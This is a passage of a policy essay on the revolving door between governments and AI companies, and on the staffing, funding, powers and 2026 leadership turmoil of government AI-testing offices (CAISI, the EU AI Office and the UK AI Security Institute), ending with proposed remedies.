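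Contacts are harder to value. Most of the political appointees these former officials knew also left office in January 2025. Lobbyists' income fell at once when the senators they had worked for left office, so if AI companies were paying mainly for current access, Biden officials should have become much less attractive that month. Companies kept them anyway, which suggests that they also wanted the officials' knowledge. The Revolving Door Project argues instead that the companies are preparing for the next Democratic administration. Both explanations could be true. The next change of party in the White House will help show how much each matters, because the officials' contacts should then become much more valuable, while the value of their knowledge should stay about the same.

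Anthropic's recent history shows how little such contacts can help under an unfriendly government. The company had hired from Biden's National Security Council, but the Pentagon still treated it as a national security risk earlier in 2026, and Anthropic had to fight the decision in court. Anthropic had also hired fewer Biden officials than OpenAI but spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, $3.53 million compared with $2.22 million.

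Critics also fear that, before they leave, officials soften decisions to please future employers. Nobody has documented this for any of the people named here. But an official who helps to shape one procurement strategy or export rule doesn't leave a long record of similar decisions to compare, as a patent examiner does, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

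### A Commission manager's two moves

The European case with the fullest public record involves a competition manager who left the Commission for a law firm and later joined a multinational. A civil society group then complained that the manager had handled files relating to the multinational and could pass on inside knowledge.

The Commission had several months to prepare for the first move. The manager gave notice on 20 August 2021, and the Commission approved the job on 1 October, 30 working days later, just in time to prevent automatic approval. The manager stayed in the department for another three and a half months, and the updated list of forbidden cases also covered that period, according to the European Ombudsman's *Inspection report on how the European Commission responded to concerns*.

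| Period | Control | How the Commission would learn of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to January 2022, still in office | Recusal from cases involving the law firm | The manager declared the conflict |
| January 2022 to January 2024 | Duty to report new jobs, and a ban on earlier cases | Notice from the former manager |
| Since January 2024 | Only the ban on earlier cases, with no end date | A question from the former manager, or a complaint |

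The ban is stricter than the American rules because it covers court appeals in the manager's old cases and forbids indirect work on those cases, such as advising colleagues who are handling them.

But the Commission can't see what someone does inside a private company. It first told the complainants that it was not concerned and had no evidence that the former manager had broken the rules. It had no routine way of collecting such evidence, so this answer gave little assurance that the manager had followed them. Under the ban, the manager can still explain how the department chooses its targets or what arguments persuade it, as long as no forbidden case or confidential information is involved. This may be the most valuable thing a former official knows for a company facing a new investigation.

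The European Ombudsman closed the case in November 2025 without finding maladministration. *Report on the inspection of documents in case 2231/2024/KR* (European Ombudsman, 2025) lists the papers inspected as the notification, the approval, the manager's reply to the proposed conditions and the correspondence of late 2024. These all came from the Commission's files, so the decision clears the Commission's handling of the case but does not assess the manager's work at the company.

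### Other European exits

The cooling-off rule failed more clearly in the case of Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for digital policy until 2014. In April 2014 she publicly attacked a Brussels court's ban on Uber. In May 2016 she joined the company's policy advisory board, just after the 18-month cooling-off period for commissioners had ended. The Commission had refused to let her join earlier. In July 2022 newspapers published leaked Uber documents which suggested that she had informally helped the company during the cooling-off period, including by approaching Dutch officials. Kroes denied having any role at Uber before May 2016. The Commission learned of the allegation from journalists, six years after the period had ended.

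Aura Salla, who had worked in the Commission's in-house think tank, became Facebook's chief lobbyist in Brussels in 2020 and entered the European Parliament in 2024. Moves from the Commission's AI staff are much harder to trace. The Commission's yearly list of such cases covers only senior officials, and the specialists who test models are mostly junior, so one of them could join an AI developer without appearing on the list.

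AI companies have also hired national politicians to deal with Brussels. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a former British chancellor led OpenAI's talks with the Commission in May 2026 about access to a new model. Rules on former Commission staff do not apply to politicians who never worked there.

In Britain, Matt Clifford, who had shaped the government's AI strategy, joined Anthropic in 2026 as managing director of international affairs. He initially planned to keep chairing a public research agency with £800 million to distribute, and offered to stay out of matters involving Anthropic. After criticism he resigned as chair, but said he would stay on as interim chair for six months. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling objected that chairing the agency gave Clifford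 confidential information about British start-ups that Anthropic might want to buy. Recusal from decisions about Anthropic would not have solved this problem, because the information concerned other companies. Darling wants a cooling-off period set by law.

### What AI policy experts believe

The main study of industry influence on American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), relies on 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts on the EU or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

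The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

| Form of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
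| Influence through the media | 7 |

The revolving door between government and industry came up in fewer than seven interviews. Some interviewees thought it was already widespread in Congress, where companies hire lobbying firms staffed by former aides. Two did not yet consider it a major issue. Others expected it to grow once rules existed, because the people who wrote the first AI rules would know the details and the officials in charge. One compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

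Two experts separately cited Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have spared it some obligations. A third expert mentioned a senior aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who moved to Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That may reflect the aide's contacts, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer and would have had a strong claim to attend anyway.

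These counts record what experts believed, and the interviewers' table may have prompted some answers. They aren't evidence of how often a company changed a policy, or of whether former officials helped it do so. According to Wei and colleagues, most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be weak or never arrive. Since early 2024, the EU has begun to apply its rules for general-purpose models and American companies have hired many more former officials, so the same experts might answer differently now.

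In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence and looked for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, and the most common patterns involved arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and companies' breaches or disputed readings of existing law. Some instances involved former policymakers who went to work for AI companies, but this was not among the most common patterns.

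Journalists covering a summit are more likely to write about speeches and lobbying than about an official who changes jobs eight months later, so the articles probably understate the revolving door. Even so, two studies using different methods found that companies' arguments get more attention than the former officials they hire. This is plausible because a company can present its arguments to every legislator at once, while a former official helps mainly with the offices they know.

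Wei and colleagues recommend stricter conflict-of-interest reviews, AI training for government ethics officers, and better pay and working conditions for regulators. The training would help with the recusal problems at the Tech Force, where someone has to notice when a design choice favours a particular supplier. Higher pay could persuade some officials to stay, but no government is likely to match the salary and shares that a leading AI developer can offer its most skilled evaluators.

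## Government offices that test AI models: CAISI, the EU AI Office and the UK's institute

Despite the gap in pay, several governments have set up offices to test developers' models. The United States has CAISI, the EU has its AI Office, and Britain has the AI Security Institute, which grew out of a 2023 taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

State capacity is hard to measure as a whole, but six of its parts can be checked: skilled staff, pay, computing power, access to models before release, legal powers and freedom to publish. An office needs most of them together, because skilled testers can't test a model its developer won't share, and a legal right to demand the model is of little use without staff who can test it.

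| | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Small, with some former laboratory researchers | More than 125, in six units | More than three times CAISI's |
| Pay | Ordinary federal scale stops at about $195,000 | EU scales, from a little over €4,000 a month for specialists on contract | About £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff |
| Computing power | Modest, with no high-security cluster of its own | Buys in some outside testing | Priority use of national supercomputers |
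| Models before release | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Legal powers | None over developers | Can demand information and access; the Commission can impose fines | None over developers |
| Freedom to publish | Reportedly restricted since June 2026 | Limited by confidentiality rules | Publishes findings, some jointly with CAISI |

### Staff and pay

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants the office to grow. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. The think tank puts the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. If CAISI spent its whole budget on such specialists, it could employ about 43. The administration's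 AI Action Plan gave the office 17 tasks, including testing Chinese models and developing voluntary standards.

The loan covered budget years 2025 and 2026 and ended on 30 September 2026. That day NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, updated its *Careers at CAISI* page, which lists six teams and marks every one as not hiring. The page doesn't include a reason, but the end of the loan and the uncertainty over who runs the office are both plausible reasons. CAISI also employs only US citizens, which excludes many researchers at American AI companies.

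Even so, the staff have a strong reputation. The head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the office's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. Transformer is a newsletter whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for the Horizon fellowships. CAISI also brings in outsiders as guest researchers and through collaborations with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

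In September 2023, Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired Britain's AI taskforce, reported that the responsible department had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived eleven weeks earlier. He had £100 million to spend and the prime minister's backing. The taskforce soon hired Jade Leung from OpenAI, and in 2024 its successor hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at Google DeepMind and previously worked at OpenAI. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed to sell his personal stakes in those that built foundation models.

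The UK institute's job advertisements have offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000, plus a generous pension. The top figure is roughly $190,000, almost the same as the American ceiling, so higher pay can't explain why the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. A better explanation is that it has almost six times the funding and can offer more posts. AI researchers also earn less in London than in San Francisco, so a government salary in London compares less badly with private-sector pay.

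How long the recruits stay matters as much as how many come. Leung is still chief technology officer three years on and also advises the prime minister on AI. But one senior official's tenure is weak evidence about turnover, which depends mostly on whether younger researchers stay after their first two or three years.

The AI Office has more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Only one of its six units has AI safety in its name, while others promote AI in health care, robotics and projects for the public good. If staff were split evenly, each unit would have about 20 people, so the office may well have fewer people testing models than CAISI does.

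Anyone interested in working at the EU AI Office can fill in a standing form, and the office says it takes people from a wide range of backgrounds. Its first recruitment drives for technology specialists, in 2024, offered contracts instead of permanent posts. Basic pay for these contract staff starts at a little over €4,000 a month, though they pay EU tax instead of national income tax and many get allowances. These contracts normally can't run beyond six years. Someone who joined in 2024 would therefore normally have to leave or win a permanent post by 2030, when their knowledge of several developers' models could be very valuable to one of those developers.

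### Computing power and access

Testing a model through the developer's own interface takes little hardware. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. That total includes between $5 million and $6 million for computing, which the institute sets at only 8 percent of staff costs and overheads.

Some tests look inside a model, which evaluators can't do through an interface alone. They need the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. The office must then host the model on machines secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists proposal for an enlarged "CAISI+", estimates that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with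 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters. Security is the expensive part, and the proposal puts the cost of setting up the whole centre at $155 million to $275 million. Until CAISI has such a facility, what it can learn about a model's inner workings depends on what the developer lets it see.

The British institute is better placed to offer staff computing power. Its recruitment material has promised them priority use of national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The European Commission sought outside help with part of the work, inviting bids in 2025 for contracts worth about €9 million to help the AI Office assess dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

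All three offices depend on developers' goodwill to see a model before release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under agreements like these, CAISI and the British institute found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies fixed them, as NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes. But a developer that expected an unpleasant result could withhold its next model, and neither the American nor the British office could do anything about it.

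The British institute now seems to get more out of its access to models than CAISI does. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. The developers write these documents, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so the comparison is suggestive at best, though it fits the difference in staff and money between the two offices.

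### Powers without tests, and tests without powers

Of the three offices, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can ask for documents, and if these aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model through an interface or with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

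These powers have gaps. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so the Commission probably can't insist on testing one before its release there. OpenAI's talks with the Commission in May 2026 over a new model were therefore a negotiation. Four months is too short to judge enforcement, because EU competition cases against technology companies have often taken years.

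The Act also sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and carry out evaluations for it. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, take no instructions from anyone, and publish a declaration of interests. On paper, these rules are stricter than those for the Commission's special advisers, such as Jim Snabe, whose declaration is still secret. The independence requirement will be difficult to apply, because many leading academic specialists have held research grants, computing credits or part-time posts from AI companies, and a strict reading would exclude some of the people best able to test a model.

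CAISI tests AI models in the United States, but other offices hold the power to restrict them. It is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. CAISI seems to have tested the company's model days earlier. According to Transformer, its findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

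The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but its work feeds into regulators' decisions. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director since September 2025 is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The list of six parts does not include being listened to by officials, but CAISI's experience in June suggests that it should.

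### CAISI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, to direct CAISI, but he lasted four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department said it had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the entry formalities. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but did not explain the change. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

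The Post's explanation is plausible. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court. The department has offered no other reason. There was also a reasonable argument against choosing Burns, though nobody seems to have made it publicly. Federal conduct standards would normally have kept him out of matters involving Anthropic for a year, which would have limited his work as testing director because Anthropic is one of the main developers. But the department could already see from his CV that he worked there when it chose him.

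His replacement, Chris Fall, had no such history. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. In May the Commerce Department announced the new testing agreements and then, without explanation, deleted the section of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

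On 2 June Trump signed the AI order he had postponed in May. It asks developers, again on a voluntary basis, to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. It also tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. Some officials thought this handed CAISI's work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

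According to the same report, which relied on unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The officials were worried that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results inside the government.

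Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should work on securing critical systems, but argued that open findings help other researchers and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and copied Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI.

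Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*), though in April the department had introduced him as the office's next director and mentioned no time limit. The department gave Johnson no further explanation (*Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director three weeks earlier, became acting head. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026).

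### What CAISI still publishes

The halt was partial. NIST's publication list shows that since June the office has released assessments of Chinese models, including two from Z.ai, and a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 done jointly with the British institute. It has also issued general guidance, such as a draft on how to measure the help people get from AI. The list has no assessment of an American model from this period.

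That gap predates the June instruction, however. The last full evaluations of American models on the list date from late 2024, when Elizabeth Kelly ran the office, so the instruction may have stopped very little that CAISI was about to publish. Its main effect may be to make it harder for the office to start publishing such results when the public most wants them.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, pointed to a more specific loss in an August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and censor answers, and to publish the results as appropriate. Relying on press reports, Khanna wrote that CAISI's latest evaluations left this out. Security can justify withholding the details of a cyberattack, but it is a poor reason to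 withhold a finding that a chatbot won't discuss Tiananmen Square. If the reports are right, either the instruction went further than its stated purpose or CAISI had become more cautious than it had been asked to be.

### Who leads the office now

Raman was still acting director in early December 2026, although in July the department had expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

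Raman's authority is less clear than his title. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly with the Commerce Department, according to an October report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By October, the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials to report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Cairncross left in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over his post (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*).

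In eight months CAISI has had two directors and an acting director, and one of its two White House overseers has been replaced. Developers deciding how much to share with CAISI don't know who will see the results next spring.

### Independence from whom

Most of the safeguards discussed so far are meant to keep officials independent of companies. Fall, who had never worked for an AI developer, met that standard better than Burns would have, but people working for the president still reportedly stopped the office from publishing its reports.

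If the Post's account is right, Burns was disqualified because he had worked for a company in dispute with the administration. Industry experience did not rule out everyone. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI earlier in his career, kept his post. Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, was given a share in managing CAISI the same month.

This is a bad test for a technical post, because the result depends on which company is out of favour. A handful of companies employ most of the people who have built frontier models. If one administration turns away people from Anthropic and the next turns away people from xAI, each will lose part of a small pool, and good candidates will hesitate to leave a secure job for one that may last four days. The test is also no guide to bias, since a researcher who left Anthropic might favour the company or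 might have left because of what they saw there.

The administration can fairly argue that CAISI is part of the executive branch, so an elected president is entitled to choose its director and decide which findings are too dangerous to release. Britain's institute is also a government body, and a minister could in principle do the same there. But public tests are valuable largely because people trust that the results would have been published whatever they were. People can't have that trust in an office's tests of American companies if its superiors can withhold a result without saying so, whether to protect a company, punish one or guard a real secret.

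### Whether only people from the laboratories can do the work

Kratsios told Congress in July that experts who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the government needs to recruit them for "tours of duty", as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The argument for relying on laboratory staff is that developers keep much of what they know secret, and that a model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions testers give it. An inexperienced tester may therefore report that a model can't do something when it can. The British institute hired from the laboratories first and built everything else around them.

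Offices that test AI models need a core of people from AI companies who know how to get the best performance out of a model. These people can teach others, so not every tester has to come from a company. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen requires biologists, and testing its hacking skills requires people who break into systems for a living. Governments already employ both in national laboratories and intelligence agencies. The Institute for Progress expects other departments to help develop many of the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

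The opposing worry is that borrowed expertise leaves the state dependent on technology companies. One reason is the career-incentive effect. Nobody has shown that it has biased an evaluation by any of the three offices, but there are too few evaluations to rule it out. Another reason is that if specialists keep leaving after two years, they take their knowledge of earlier models with them, and the office has to ask the same companies for new people each time.

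Both positions focus on staff, but staffing isn't the main reason the offices in Washington and London depend on developers. Even if every CAISI employee had come from a university, a developer could still decline to hand over its next model. Hübert and colleagues' theory that companies lose influence when their experts join the government assumes that the government builds a team able to make policy without the companies. Christiano's skills benefit the public less in an office with $15 million, no powers and restricted reports than they would in one that could act on his findings.

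The government may come to depend even more on AI companies. Under the White House's September accord with six leading developers, Jay Clayton may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). CAISI could then end up testing companies' models against standards the companies wrote.

### Proposed remedies

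Higher pay is the most popular proposal and one of the cheapest. Giving 50 specialists an extra $200,000 a year each would cost $10 million, which equals everything Congress gave CAISI in 2026 but is a tiny part of the federal budget. The Institute for Progress suggests paying senior researchers above the ordinary ceiling by using special pay scales for scientists, which NIST can already use. Even a $400,000 salary would not match the shares that a leading developer can offer, though it might be enough for people who want to do the work but can't justify the financial sacrifice to their families.

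CAISI is closer to getting the money to hire more people. The president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for it, close to the $26 million the think tank says a minimal version of the office would need. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would make CAISI permanent and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Matching Britain's spending as a share of the government budget would take $850 million, though an evaluation office doesn't need to grow in proportion to the size of its government.

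Career posts would preserve institutional memory better than tours of duty. Kratsios's tour-of-duty model suits the few people who know the newest methods, but the staff who run the tests, keep the records and remember what developers promised could be permanent civil servants. A permanent legal basis would help recruit them, which is the strongest argument for Obernolte's bill.

Divestment is simple to require, and Hogarth set a good precedent. Shares in unlisted companies are harder to sell, and the rule would also have to cover unvested shares, because an evaluator still earning stock from a developer is in much the same position as a Tech Force manager on leave. Selling shares removes the financial stake but not the hope of returning to the company. To address that, an office would need a cooling-off period covering the companies whose models the person had tested.

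A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including fellowships at CAISI. Unless the foundation refused money from AI developers, those companies could end up helping to pay the people who test their models. Donations from philanthropic foundations would be less troubling, but this would give a few funders the same influence over who works on AI at CAISI that they already have in Congress through the fellowships they fund.

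Public computing power matters most for tests that need a model's weights. The Federation of American Scientists, which once ran the talent hub that Schmidt Futures helped to fund, wants a secure government computing facility for these tests, with the Energy Department's laboratories handling less sensitive work. Its proposal also asks the White House to study whether CAISI needs legal power to demand access to models. The facility and the legal power belong together because the facility would go unused if developers withheld their weights, and developers have good reason to withhold them from an office that can't protect them.

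Another draft bill, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would move CAISI out of NIST and let it license private auditors. Developers would have to hire these auditors but would not have to follow their advice. This would spread testing across more organisations, but the auditors would depend on developers for income, and CAISI staff might later want jobs with the auditors they had licensed.

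None of these measures would have kept Burns in his job or the reports in public view. Even if the office were permanent, a president could still replace its director and an aide could still hold back a result. Congress could give the director a fixed term, as it does for the head of the Government Accountability Office, who serves 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. But that office belongs to Congress, and courts might not accept the same protection for an executive branch official. A duty to publish would be easier to defend. CAISI could be required to release a summary of every evaluation within a set time, leaving out dangerous details but saying that it had done so.
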